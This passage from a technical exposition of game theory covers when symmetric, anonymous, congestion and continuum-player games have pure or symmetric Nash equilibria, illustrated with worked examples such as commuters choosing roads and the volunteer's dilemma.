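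The case for the symmetric equilibrium is therefore good when the players are strangers who meet once, and much weaker when they are colleagues or neighbours who know each other. We cannot infer which situation the players are in from the payoffs alone.

### Infinite strategy sets

Nash's theorem applies to finite games. An infinite game may have no equilibrium, as when two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria* (Fey, 2012) gives two examples of symmetric games that have equilibria but no symmetric ones.

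Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. Suppose Ana playing s and Ben playing t is an equilibrium. By symmetry, so is Ana playing t and Ben playing s. Nash noted that equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable, so Ana's s from the first equilibrium and Ben's s from the second also form an equilibrium.

Interchangeability can fail with three players. Plan describes a game in which each player chooses left or right, and a player who differs from the other two takes half a point from each. Any profile with one odd player out is an equilibrium, since no player can gain by switching. But if each player uses her strategy from the equilibrium in which she alone chooses left, all three choose left, and any of them would gain by switching. Because the game is finite, it also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each player chooses left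 or right with equal probability.

*Symmetric zero-sum games with only asymmetric equilibria* (Xefteris, 2015) shows that infinite games with more than two players may have no symmetric equilibrium even if they are zero-sum. One example is the Hotelling–Downs model of elections with three candidates. Each candidate chooses a position on a line, people vote for the nearest candidate, and the one with the most votes wins.

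Suppose voters' views are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and three candidates care only about winning. Positions of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.60 are an equilibrium. The candidate at 0.60 wins with half of the votes. The candidates at 0.39 and 0.40 get 39.5% and 10.5%, and neither can win by moving alone. For example, if the candidate at 0.39 moves to just right of 0.60, she gets almost 40%, but the candidate at 0.40 now gets 50%.

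This version has no symmetric equilibrium. If all three candidates draw their positions from the same distribution, each wins a third of the time. If that distribution never puts a candidate exactly at 0.5, a candidate who moves there wins whenever both rivals are on the same side of her, which happens at least half the time. If the distribution does put some probability on 0.5, either that position or one just beside it still wins more than a third of the time.

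The fixed-point argument fails here because payoffs are discontinuous. If all three candidates stand at 0.5, each has a one-third chance of winning, but a candidate who moves slightly to one side gets almost half of the votes and is certain to win. Fey's example also has discontinuous payoffs. Its action set is compact, which for a set of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its end points. Rachmilevitch (2023), in a paper also called *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria*, constructed two-player examples with continuous payoffs but action sets that are not compact. These games have equilibria but no symmetric ones, even in mixed strategies.

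With compact action sets and continuous payoffs, the fixed-point argument works again for mixed strategies. Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games*, show that a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies exists if, in addition, the strategy set is convex and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in her own strategy, so that it cannot have two separate peaks. Pricing on a circle satisfies these conditions. If a firm's neighbours charge m on average, its best price is (1 + m)/2, so the common price p in a symmetric equilibrium satisfies p = (1 + p)/2. All the firms therefore charge 1, the highest price allowed.

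### Ruling out asymmetric equilibria

Economists who have found a symmetric equilibrium often want to know whether there are asymmetric ones too, which can be hard to determine even with two players if they have many strategies. *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria* (2014) converts any two-player game into a symmetric one that has an asymmetric equilibrium exactly when the original game has more than one equilibrium. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so finding an asymmetric equilibrium is NP-hard too. This means that a fast general method for finding one would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution.

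The question is easier when players choose numbers, such as prices or quantities, and their best replies change smoothly. *Equilibria in symmetric games* (Hefti, 2017) studies totally symmetric games in which each player chooses from an interval and has a single best reply. Such a game has no asymmetric equilibria if, when the choices of all but two players are fixed, the slope of one remaining player's best reply to the other's choice is always greater than −1.

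To see why, suppose Ana chooses 2 and Ben chooses 5 in some equilibrium. Identical players have the same best-reply function, so it must give 2 against 5 and 5 against 2. As the opponent's choice rises from 2 to 5, the best reply falls from 5 to 2, so the average slope is −1. If the function is smooth, the mean value theorem implies that its slope is −1 somewhere in between, which the condition forbids. Hefti extends the argument to best replies that have isolated kinks or reach the end of the interval.

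Hefti applies the condition to Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and the price depends on total output. Suppose two firms face a price of 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If one firm makes y units, the other's best reply is (60 − y)/2. The slope of this best reply is −1/2, so the only equilibrium is symmetric, with both firms making 20 units.

Now suppose production gets cheaper with scale, so that x units cost 90x − 0.75x². The best reply becomes 2(10 − y), with slope −2, when y is below 10, and zero otherwise. There is still a symmetric equilibrium, in which each firm makes about 6.7 units, but there are also two asymmetric ones, in which one firm makes 20 units and the other makes none. In general, Hefti's condition for ruling out asymmetric equilibria in this model is that the price must fall with output faster than marginal cost does.

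The condition is more complicated when each player makes two choices. Hefti studies two firms that choose both a price and how much to advertise. In his model, one firm can charge more and advertise more than the other in equilibrium only if the products are close substitutes or the marginal cost of advertising rises slowly. The firm with the higher price never advertises less in equilibrium.

If a higher choice by one player makes the others want to choose higher too, the slope is positive and the condition holds automatically. But the argument needs total symmetry, because the two remaining players must be in the same position once the others' choices are fixed. Plan shows that four players in a ring can have an equilibrium in which they choose 1, 3, 2 and 4, even though each responds to higher choices by choosing higher.

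A weaker result does carry over to weakly symmetric games with such responses. These games have a highest and a lowest pure equilibrium, and Plan shows that both are symmetric. If Ana chose more than Ben in the highest equilibrium, some symmetry of the game would give another equilibrium in which Ben chooses as much as Ana did, so the first would not be the highest. So a game with only one symmetric pure equilibrium has no other pure equilibria. This is true of the firms on the circle, who all charge 1.

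### When everyone shares one payoff

In the volunteer's dilemma, players could do better than in the symmetric equilibrium even if they all used the same strategy. The best shared strategy for ten players is to help with probability 0.28, which leaves only a 3.6% chance that nobody helps and gives everyone an expected payoff of 0.82 instead of 0.5. But this is not an equilibrium, because each player would rather stay passive. The other nine all stay passive only 5% of the time, so a player who helps gains an expected 0.05 and loses 0.5.

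The problem disappears if the ten people are a team and each receives the team's average payoff. One person's help then lowers each member's payoff by 0.05 and raises it by the same amount in expectation, so nobody can gain by changing alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that whenever all players receive the same payoff, any symmetric profile that no small symmetric change can improve is a Nash equilibrium. A single player then cannot gain even by making a large change.

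Their proof supposes that one player could raise the common payoff by g by switching to some action. Let each of the n players switch to that action with a small probability δ. The chance that exactly one player's action changes is about nδ, which adds about nδg to the expected payoff. The chance that two or more actions change is proportional to δ², so the unknown effects of those changes become negligible compared with this gain as δ shrinks. The small symmetric change therefore raises the expected payoff, so the original profile was not a local optimum.

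Emmons and colleagues are interested in machine learning, where engineers often train one policy and give it to every agent. If training reaches a symmetric local optimum, retraining a single agent cannot improve the result, but retraining two or more may. Their example has two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. Both taxis receive a payoff of 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. The best symmetric strategy is for each taxi to choose either group with equal probability, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. If only one taxi changes its strategy, the payoff stays at 1.5. But if one chooses home with probability 0.5 + d and the other with probability 0.5 − d, the payoff rises to 1.5 + 2d². It keeps rising with d until one taxi always chooses home and the other always chooses work.

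The same thing happens in most games where the symmetric optimum is mixed. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside a class of degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum withstands small joint changes in the players' strategies if and only if it is pure. In their example of the pure case, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If they all randomised in the same way, they would usually miss the higher payoff, so the best symmetric strategy is for all of them to choose a. Small joint changes from there lower their expected payoff, even though they would earn more if one switched to b and the rest to c.

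A pure optimum can be fragile in a degenerate game, where at least two players are indifferent between their equilibrium action and another one. Suppose two players each get 1 if either chooses a, slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. The best symmetric profile is for both to choose a. But neither player loses by deviating alone, so they can gain if one moves a little probability from a to b and the other moves a little from a to c.

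To find out how common unstable optima are, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions, and searched each game for the best symmetric strategy. When payoffs were random, this strategy was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the numbers of players and actions. In coordination games, where the highest payoffs come from everyone choosing the same action, the best symmetric strategy was always pure.

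## When does a finite anonymous game have an equilibrium without randomising?

A finite anonymous game need not have a pure equilibrium, but several common classes always do. These include symmetric games with two strategies, and games in which each player chooses a single resource and never benefits when more players choose it. If no single opponent can change a player's payoff much, the game has at least an approximate pure equilibrium. Theorists have long looked for such classes, partly because it is awkward to think of rational decisions as coin tosses, as Azrieli and Shmaya point out in *Lipschitz games* (2011).

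### Two strategies and one payoff function

Cheng and colleagues proved that every finite symmetric game with two strategies has a pure equilibrium. In such a game with n players, let g(m) be what a player gains by choosing strategy 1 instead of strategy 2 when m of the other n − 1 players choose strategy 1. All players share the same g.

If g(0) is zero or negative, nobody gains by being the first to choose strategy 1, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose strategy 2. If g(n − 1) is zero or positive, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose strategy 1. Otherwise g(0) is positive and g(n − 1) is negative, so there is a smallest m at which g(m) is zero or negative, and it is an equilibrium for exactly m players to choose strategy 1. Each of these players sees m − 1 others choosing strategy 1, and g(m − 1) is positive, so she would lose by switching. Each of the remaining players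 sees m others choosing strategy 1, and g(m) is not positive, so she would not gain by switching.

For the original commuters, the gain from choosing road A falls from 15 minutes to 5 and then to −5, so it first stops being positive at m = 2. This gives the equilibria with two drivers on A. In other games g may change sign many times, but the proof needs only one change from positive to non-positive.

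*Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* turns this argument into a fast search. If g is positive at the midpoint of the range, a suitable sign change must lie in the upper half. Otherwise, one lies in the lower half. With 1,000 players, about ten halvings are enough, so the search reads only a few dozen of the 2,000 payoffs in the table.

A third strategy can rule out a pure equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors, where at least one player could always have won by choosing differently. Giving players different payoff functions can also rule one out, even with only two strategies. In matching pennies, the loser would always have won by turning over her coin.

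Adding players does not remove this problem. *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* describes a game in which half of the n players want to be in the majority and half want to be in the minority. Strategy 2 always gives a payoff of 1/2. Strategy 1 gives a majority-seeker (2x + 1)/(2n) and a minority-seeker 1 minus that amount, where x is the number of other players who choose strategy 1. Whenever more than half of the players choose the same strategy, at least one of them is a minority-seeker, who wants to switch. If the players split evenly, every majority-seeker wants to switch, because her own move would create a majority. So there is no pure equilibrium. But in an even split nobody can gain more than 1/(2n) by switching, which is 0.005 with 100 players.

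### Congestion games

In Rosenthal's congestion games, each player chooses a combination of facilities, such as the stretches of road that make up a route. Each facility gives all its users the same payoff, which depends only on the number of users. A player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the facilities she chooses. If all players have the same combinations to choose from, the game is totally symmetric.

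These games always have a pure equilibrium, however many strategies there are. The proof uses a potential, which is a number attached to each profile that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who moves. When each player uses one facility, Milchtaich writes it as

P = Σₖ [Sₖ(1) + Sₖ(2) + … + Sₖ(nₖ)],

where nₖ is the number of players using facility k and Sₖ(m) is the payoff from it when m players use it. If a player leaves facility k, the sum loses its last term for k, Sₖ(nₖ), which was her payoff. If she joins facility j, the sum gains Sⱼ(nⱼ + 1), which is her new payoff. The change in P is therefore her own gain or loss.

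For the commuters we can use travel times instead of payoffs, so that an improvement lowers the potential.

| Drivers on A | Potential | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 10 + 25 + 25 = 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 + 20 + 25 = 55 | 65 |
| 3 | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 | 90 |

When one driver is already on A, a second driver who moves there from B cuts her journey from 25 minutes to 20, and the potential falls from 60 to 55. The potential is lowest with two drivers on A. No driver can then lower it by moving alone, so none can shorten her journey that way.

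Every improving move lowers the potential, and a finite game has finitely many profiles. Players who make improving moves one at a time must therefore eventually stop, whatever order they move in, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called this the finite improvement property.

The potential differs from the total travel time, which is lowest when only one driver takes A. That arrangement is not an equilibrium, because a second driver would save five minutes by switching to A, although she would add ten minutes to the first driver's journey.

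The players may also take a very long time to stop. Brandt and colleagues cite a proof that finding a pure equilibrium of a symmetric congestion game is PLS-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of finding a solution that no small change improves. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems in general, but one exists for symmetric congestion games in which everyone travels between the same two points of a network.

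### When players value congestion differently

Milchtaich lets each player have her own payoff function, but assumes that she chooses only one resource and that her payoff never rises when more players choose it. One of his examples is a 1979 experiment in which six sticklebacks could feed at either end of a tank. On average, they divided themselves in proportion to the food supplied at each end. No fish could have eaten faster by changing ends. Milchtaich's results imply that such an arrangement also exists when there are many feeding places and the animals differ in their tastes or in their fear of predators.

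With only two resources, these games have the finite improvement property. Suppose instead that the players could go round in a cycle of improving moves, and consider a move that makes resource 2 as crowded as it gets during the cycle. The player who makes this move prefers resource 2 at its most crowded to resource 1 at its emptiest, so she will never want to go back, and the players cannot return to where they started.

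With three resources, they can. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose café A, B or C. Ana's payoff is 4 at A if she is alone and 1 if Ben is there too, 3 at B, and 2 at C. Ben's payoff is 4 at B if he is alone and 1 if Ana is there too, 3 at A, and 2 at C. These numbers satisfy the inequalities in Milchtaich's two-player example. If Ana starts at C and Ben at B, they can make the following moves.

| Move | Payoff before | Payoff after |
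|---|---|---|
| Ana goes from C to B | 2 | 3 |
| Ben goes from B to C | 1 | 2 |
| Ana goes from B to A | 3 | 4 |
| Ben goes from C to A | 2 | 3 |
| Ana goes from A to C | 1 | 2 |
| Ben goes from A to B | 3 | 4 |

They are now back where they started, although every move was an improvement. A potential would have to rise six times and end at its original value, so this game has none. It still has two pure equilibria, one with Ana at A and Ben at B, and one with their positions swapped.

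Ana could have avoided the cycle by going straight to A, which was her best reply at the start. Milchtaich shows that two players who always choose best replies must eventually stop moving. Three players can cycle forever even when they always choose best replies, but in his example this happens only if they keep moving in one particular order.

To prove that a pure equilibrium always exists, Milchtaich adds the players one at a time. Suppose those already present are in equilibrium, and a newcomer takes the resource she likes best. That resource now has one extra user and every other resource has as many as before, so only the users of that resource can have a reason to move. If one of them moves, she goes to her own best choice, which then has the extra user instead.

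This continues, with exactly one resource having an extra user at any time. A player who has moved does not move again before the next arrival, because she chose her resource when it had the extra user and the others did not. Later changes cannot make it more crowded, or the others less crowded, than they were then. The kth arrival therefore takes at most k steps, so building an equilibrium for n players takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 210 for 20 players.

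If all n players are present from the start, some sequence of best replies still leads from any profile to an equilibrium. With r resources, this sequence needs at most r × n(n + 1)/2 moves. Players who move in random order will therefore reach an equilibrium with probability 1, although they may revisit earlier profiles first.

A game can still have a potential despite some differences between its players. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* considers players who differ only by fixed amounts, like the ten minutes that Cleo adds to any journey on road B. If each player uses one resource and all players add equally to congestion, these games still have a potential in the weaker sense of a number that rises with every improving move. For the commuters, we get this number by adding ten to the original potential whenever Cleo is on B.

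The existence result can fail if players contribute unequally to congestion, as cars and lorries do. Milchtaich gives an example with three resources and three players, whose weights are 1, 2 and 3. Each player has two useful options, labelled left and right, and wants to choose the opposite of the player before her in a ring. With only two options, three players in a ring cannot all differ from the player before them, so there is no pure equilibrium.

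The assumption of one resource per player matters too. *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* studies players who choose whole routes through a network, where the same congestion can delay different players by different amounts. These games may have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even with two players.

### Many players with little influence

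The majority–minority game has no pure equilibrium, but an even split comes very close to one. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that every anonymous game with Lipschitz payoffs also has a pure near-equilibrium. Payoffs are Lipschitz if no player's payoff changes by more than a small amount δ when one opponent changes her choice. In the majority–minority game, δ is 1/n. Liu stresses that anonymity does not imply a small δ. If a project succeeds only when at least half of the players join, one person's decision can change everyone's payoff from 0 to 1.

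Daskalakis and Papadimitriou instead measure influence by λ, the change in payoff per unit of distance between count vectors. When one opponent switches, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the distance is 2 and δ is at most 2λ. They show that a game with k strategies has a pure ε-equilibrium with ε at most a constant times k²λ.

For example, suppose 100 people are each choosing whether to go to a beach or stay at home. If 59 people were there, all 100 would want to go, and if 60 were there, all 100 would want to stay at home. The number who want to go never equals the number at the beach, because it jumps from 100 to 0. But if we join these two points with a straight line, the two numbers are equal at about 59.4. This suggests sending 59 or 60 people to the beach and keeping the others at home. Everyone is then playing a best reply to either 59 or 60 people being there. One person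 makes little difference, so nobody can gain much by switching.

In general, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proceed as follows.

1. They leave out one player, find the others' best replies to each count vector, and fill in the gaps between count vectors by interpolation. Brouwer's theorem then gives a point that the interpolated replies map to itself. This point is a weighted average of the players' replies to at most k neighbouring count vectors.
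2. They give every player her best reply to one of these vectors, and then move some players to their best replies to the others, in proportion to the weights. The vectors are close together, so a best reply to one is nearly a best reply to all.
3. They round the number of players who move between each pair of strategies to a whole number. There are about k² pairs, so rounding can shift the counts by an amount of order k², which is where the square in the error comes from. Hall's theorem on matchings guarantees enough different players for all the moves.
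4. They add the missing player's best reply, which hardly affects the others.

For a fixed number of strategies, an algorithm can find such a profile in time proportional to the length of the payoff tables. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that the error need only grow in proportion to k, and Azrieli and Shmaya proved it, with an error of at most 2kδ. Their proof first lets players choose mixtures and evaluates payoffs at the average counts. They then take an equilibrium of this modified game and use the Shapley–Folkman theorem to replace all but k − 1 of the mixtures with pure strategies without changing the total counts. Finally, they choose a pure strategy for each of the remaining players, which changes the counts only slightly.

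With three strategies, 1,000 players and δ = 0.001, this guarantees an error of at most 0.006, while the constants in Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's proof give 0.056. No general guarantee can be much smaller than δ, because in every pure profile of the majority–minority game, some player can gain at least δ/2 by switching strategies.

For games that are not anonymous, Azrieli and Shmaya also guarantee a pure equilibrium with error δ√(8n log(2kn)) when each player has k strategies. This is much weaker than the guarantee for anonymous games. The table compares the two guarantees when each player has two strategies and each opponent can change a payoff by 1/n.

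| Players | Error with anonymity | Error without anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 0.011 |

The proof that does not assume anonymity starts from a mixed equilibrium and has each player draw an action from her mixed strategy. If each draw has little effect, all players' payoffs are likely to be close to what they expected, so at least one outcome of the draws is an approximate equilibrium. The proof does not give a fast way to find that outcome. According to *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021), it was still unknown how closely algorithms could match the accuracy the proof guarantees.

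The bound for games without anonymity is nearly the best possible. Azrieli and Shmaya imagine a square of lights in which each row and each column has a player with a switch that reverses all its lights. Row players want the lights in their rows on, and column players want the lights in their columns off. When the square is large, the game has no pure 1/3-equilibrium for some starting arrangements, with payoffs between −1 and 1 and δ = 60/√n. In an anonymous game with a fixed number of strategies, the error would shrink to zero as δ does.

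Random draws from a mixed equilibrium do not explain why anonymous games do so much better. Azrieli and Shmaya describe a town whose residents like the restaurant to be busy but not crowded. Going out is worth 1 if the number of diners is close to half the town, and less as the number moves further away. Staying at home is always worth about 1/2. If everyone tosses a coin, the restaurant is pleasant on about half of evenings, so everyone is indifferent between going out and staying at home. But on most evenings, either the restaurant is pleasant and the people at home wish they had gone, or it is unpleasant and the diners wish they had stayed at home. In some approximate equilibria, the number of diners makes going out worth about 1/2, but coin tosses rarely produce these in a large town.

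### Players who revise one at a time

Best-reply dynamics are a simple model of how players might reach a pure equilibrium. Players revise their choices one at a time, each switching to a best reply to what the others are currently doing. In Rosenthal's games they always reach a pure equilibrium this way, but in most games whether they do depends on the order in which they revise. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (2021) found that players who take turns in a fixed cycle reach a pure equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of large games. If the order is random, they reach one in almost all large games that have one.

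In *Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games*, Babichenko (2013) studied anonymous games with two strategies in which each player has little influence. He constructed a best-reply process that reaches an approximate equilibrium in at most cn log n steps, where n is the number of players and c is a constant. With 1,000 players and c = 1, this is about 6,900 steps, or roughly seven per player, but a larger c would raise the figure. Goldberg, Marmolejo Cossío and Wu describe the process as randomised and its convergence as highly probable but not certain.

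The process cannot always settle, since some games, such as the majority–minority game, have no pure equilibrium. But Babichenko shows that, in the long run, the players are away from approximate equilibrium for at most a fraction e^(−c′n) of the time, where n is the number of players and c′ is another positive constant.

*Fast Convergence of Best-Reply Dynamics in Aggregative Games* extends both results to games in which payoffs depend on an aggregate of the players' choices. The number of steps again grows only slightly faster than n, and the paper shows this bound is tight.

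### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

We can check whether a general game has a pure equilibrium by going through its payoff table and testing each combination of choices. An anonymous game with few strategies has a short table, but one count vector can stand for many combinations, perhaps only one of which is an equilibrium. With 20 players and three strategies, there are 231 ways to divide the players among the strategies, but there are 133 million ways to choose which players make up a 7–7–6 split alone.

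Brandt and colleagues avoid checking all these assignments. They fix the number of players on each strategy and treat each strategy as having that many places to fill. For each player, they list the strategies that would be best replies if she took one of those places. A pure equilibrium with these numbers exists exactly when the places can be filled so that every player gets a strategy on her own list.

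The three-player game with only an asymmetric equilibrium shows how this works. Suppose there are two places on the left and one on the right. Player 1 would accept either side, because she would be indifferent between staying and switching if placed on the left, and would strictly prefer to stay if placed on the right. Players 2 and 3 would accept only the left. So the only equilibrium with this split has players 2 and 3 on the left and player 1 on the right.

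By Hall's theorem, such an assignment is possible exactly when every set of strategies has at least as many places as there are players whose lists contain only strategies from that set. With three strategies, there are only seven non-empty sets to check, however many players there are. For any fixed number of strategies, the whole test therefore takes polynomial time.

Symmetric games are easier still. Players who choose the same strategy are in the same position, so if one assignment of players to strategies is an equilibrium, so is every other assignment with the same number of players on each strategy. Brandt and colleagues show that this puts symmetric games in a strictly lower complexity class, but the advantage disappears with even two different payoff functions.

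Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists becomes NP-complete for anonymous, symmetric and self-anonymous games when the number of strategies grows in proportion to the number of players. The payoff tables are also no longer short, so Brandt and colleagues assume that a compact formula or circuit gives the payoffs.

For self-anonymous games, the proof starts from a logical circuit with yes-or-no inputs. Deciding whether any combination of inputs makes the output "yes" is a standard NP-complete problem. The game has two strategies for each input, one meaning "yes" and the other "no", and one spare strategy. If each input has exactly one player choosing one of its two strategies, the counts describe a combination of inputs. If that combination makes the output "yes", everyone gets the highest payoff, 1, so the profile is an equilibrium. In every other case, player 1 gets 1 if an even number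 of players choose the spare strategy, and player 2 gets 1 if an odd number do. Whichever of them gets 0 can get 1 by moving to or from the spare strategy, so the profile is not an equilibrium. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when some combination of inputs makes the output "yes".

Self-symmetric games are the exception because they always have a pure equilibrium, namely any profile that maximises the common payoff. Finding a pure equilibrium is still PLS-hard when the number of strategies grows with the number of players.

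## What equilibria exist when there is a continuum of players?

A game with a continuum of players has an equilibrium in pure strategies whenever there are finitely many actions and payoffs vary continuously with the share of players choosing each action. If players choose from an interval of actions, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and its existence can depend on how we model the set of players.

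A continuum of players simplifies the analysis because each player has zero weight. In a finite game, a player who switches actions changes the counts that everyone else faces, and each player faces slightly different counts because her own choice is excluded. In a continuum game, all players respond to the same distribution of actions, and no single player can change it.

The majority–minority game has no pure equilibrium with finitely many players, but its continuum version has one. Strategy 1 now gives a majority-seeker x and a minority-seeker 1 − x, where x is the share of players who choose it, and strategy 2 still gives everyone 1/2. If half of the players choose strategy 1, both strategies give everyone 1/2, and a single player's switch does not change x, so the even split is an exact equilibrium.

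### Dividing the players instead of tossing coins

Schmeidler's 1973 model labels the players with the numbers from 0 to 1. A group's weight is the length of its set of labels, so the players from 0.2 to 0.5 make up 30% of the population. Length extends from intervals to a much larger class of sets, called measurable sets, but not to every set. The model requires the players who choose each action to form a measurable set, since otherwise their share would be undefined. A profile is an equilibrium if almost every player, meaning all but a set of weight zero, chooses a best reply to the resulting shares.

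Suppose a continuum of identical commuters choose between the two roads. Road A takes 30x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, so it again takes 10, 20 or 30 minutes when one third, two thirds or all of the drivers use it. Road B always takes 25 minutes. The roads are equally fast when x = 5/6, so in one equilibrium the drivers with labels up to 5/6 take A and the rest take B. Each driver would be just as happy to take A with probability 5/6, but she need not randomise, because the drivers can split in that proportion. Three drivers could not, since 5/6 of three is 2.5.

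The general proof uses the same idea. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) gives a short version based on the work of Mas-Colell and Kali Rath. Given any list of shares p, each player chooses a best reply to it. Some players may have several best replies, so p can lead to many different new lists of shares. If the set of these new lists is convex, Kakutani's theorem gives a p that is one of the new lists it leads to.

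To see why this set is convex, suppose two plans each give every player a best reply, one producing shares q and the other shares r. We can sort the players by the pair of actions the two plans assign them, which gives at most nine groups when there are three actions. If half of each group follows the first plan and half follows the second, everyone still plays a best reply, and the new shares are halfway between q and r. Dividing the groups in other proportions gives every other point between them. Nash needed mixed strategies to make his set of best replies convex, but here we only need to be able to divide any group of players in any proportion.

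The theorem also requires continuous payoffs. Suppose road A takes 10 minutes if fewer than half of the drivers use it and an hour otherwise. Everyone wants to take A when x is below 1/2 and B when x is 1/2 or more, so no value of x is an equilibrium.

### Mas-Colell's joint distributions

Mas-Colell's 1984 version leaves out the players' labels. It describes the population by the distribution of characteristics, which here means payoff functions, and looks for a joint distribution of characteristics and actions. Carmona (2005), in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, states the two conditions that make a joint distribution an equilibrium:

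1. The share of players with each characteristic is the same as in the given population.
2. Almost all the weight is on pairs in which the action is a best reply, for a player with that characteristic, to the overall distribution of actions.

For example, suppose road B feels like 25 minutes to half the commuters and 26 minutes to the other half. Then the following joint distribution is an equilibrium.

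| How long road B feels | On road A | On road B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 26 minutes | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The totals in the last column match the population, so the first condition holds. Altogether 5/6 of the drivers are on A, so it takes 25 minutes. The first group is indifferent and the second prefers A, so the second condition holds too. The table shows how many members of the first group take A, but not which ones.

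Leaving out this information makes it much easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. If two joint distributions satisfy the conditions for a given distribution of actions, so does any average of them, and we can take that average without dividing up actual players. Mas-Colell's theorem therefore holds for any compact set of actions, including an interval, as long as payoffs are continuous.

An equilibrium in pure strategies always gives an equilibrium distribution, because we can count how many players with each characteristic choose each action. Carmona showed that, conversely, a pure equilibrium produces any given equilibrium distribution if the characteristics are countable, meaning that we could list them one after another. If only the actions are countable, there is still a pure equilibrium with the same overall shares of actions, but it may not match the joint distribution of characteristics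 and actions. *On the equivalence of large individualized and distributionalized games* (Khan, Rath and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this mismatch with two actions. The mismatch can arise when every player has a different characteristic, because a joint distribution can split the weight at each characteristic equally between two actions, while the only player with that characteristic must choose one.

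### An interval of actions

With infinitely many actions, this mismatch can leave a game with no pure equilibrium. He, Sun and Sun (2017) show why with a simple game in *Modeling infinitely many agents*. The players have labels t between 0 and 1, and each chooses an action a between −1 and 1. Player t's payoff is −(a + t)²(a − t)², which reaches its maximum of zero at a = t and a = −t. For instance, player 0.3 is indifferent between 0.3 and −0.3 and prefers both to every other action.

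One equilibrium distribution puts half of the weight at each characteristic on t and half on −t, which spreads the actions evenly from −1 to 1. No pure strategy profile can produce this even spread. If one did, the players choosing their positive action would make up exactly half of every interval of labels, however short. But by Lebesgue's density theorem, any measurable set with positive length fills more than 99% of some short interval. A finite population could come close to an even spread if players alternated between positive and negative actions in order of their labels, but this is impossible in a continuum because no label comes immediately after another.

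This game still has pure equilibria, such as the one in which everyone chooses t. To get a game with none, we need payoffs that rule out every distribution except the even spread. Khan, Rath and Sun (1994) gave counterexamples of this kind in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum*, settling a question open since Schmeidler's paper.

To build such a game, let d be the largest gap, across all points, between the share of players whose actions are below a point and the share that would be below it if actions were spread evenly. Player t's payoff falls by the distance between t and the absolute value of her action, so she still wants to choose t or −t. She also gets a small bonus that depends on d. This bonus makes players with labels from 0 to d strictly prefer their positive action, those from d to 2d their negative action, those from 2d to 3d their positive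 action, and so on. The bonus shrinks to zero as d does, which keeps the payoffs continuous.

Suppose there is a pure equilibrium in which the largest gap, d, is positive. The players then choose positive and negative actions in alternate stripes of width d. But these stripes spread the actions so evenly that the largest gap is at most d/2, which is a contradiction. So d must be 0, which requires a perfectly even spread, and no pure profile can produce that. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

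Although the game has no exact equilibrium in pure strategies, it has approximate ones. If the players use very narrow stripes, d is close to zero, so the bonuses are tiny and nobody can gain much by switching. The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, as do all games of this kind, according to *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (2024).

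When actions form an interval, a pure equilibrium exists if payoffs depend only on the average action rather than the whole distribution. Rath (1992), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, proved this for any compact set of actions, where each action is described by finitely many numbers. In the example, an even spread has an average of zero, which a pure profile can match if players with labels t below about 0.707 choose t and the rest choose −t.

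### Richer sets of players

He and colleagues' second game has the same distribution of tastes as the first, but two players share each taste. Each player t below 1/2 has the taste that player 2t had in the first game, and every other player t has the taste that player 2t − 1 had. The first half of the population can choose positive actions and the second half negative ones, which gives an exactly even spread. The equilibria of a game on the unit interval therefore depend on more than the distribution of tastes.

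The extra players help because players with the same taste can choose different actions, which they can't do in a symmetric equilibrium, where everyone with the same taste chooses the same action. Mas-Colell showed that a symmetric pure equilibrium exists if there are finitely many actions and no single taste belongs to a positive share of the population. In 1995, Rath, Sun and Yamashige showed that this is no longer true when the set of actions is only assumed to be compact. The game with the bonus is a counterexample. No two of its players have the same taste, so any pure equilibrium would be symmetric. If we add a second player for each taste, an equilibrium exists, but only because the two players in each pair choose opposite actions.

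Two players per taste are not enough for every game, since another game might need to divide the players with each taste into thirds. He and colleagues propose a general condition called nowhere equivalence. It requires every group with positive weight to contain a subgroup that we cannot pick out by tastes alone, even if we ignore differences of zero weight. The original game fails this test because tastes identify every player. The game with two players per taste also fails, because tastes still identify every player within the first half of the population.

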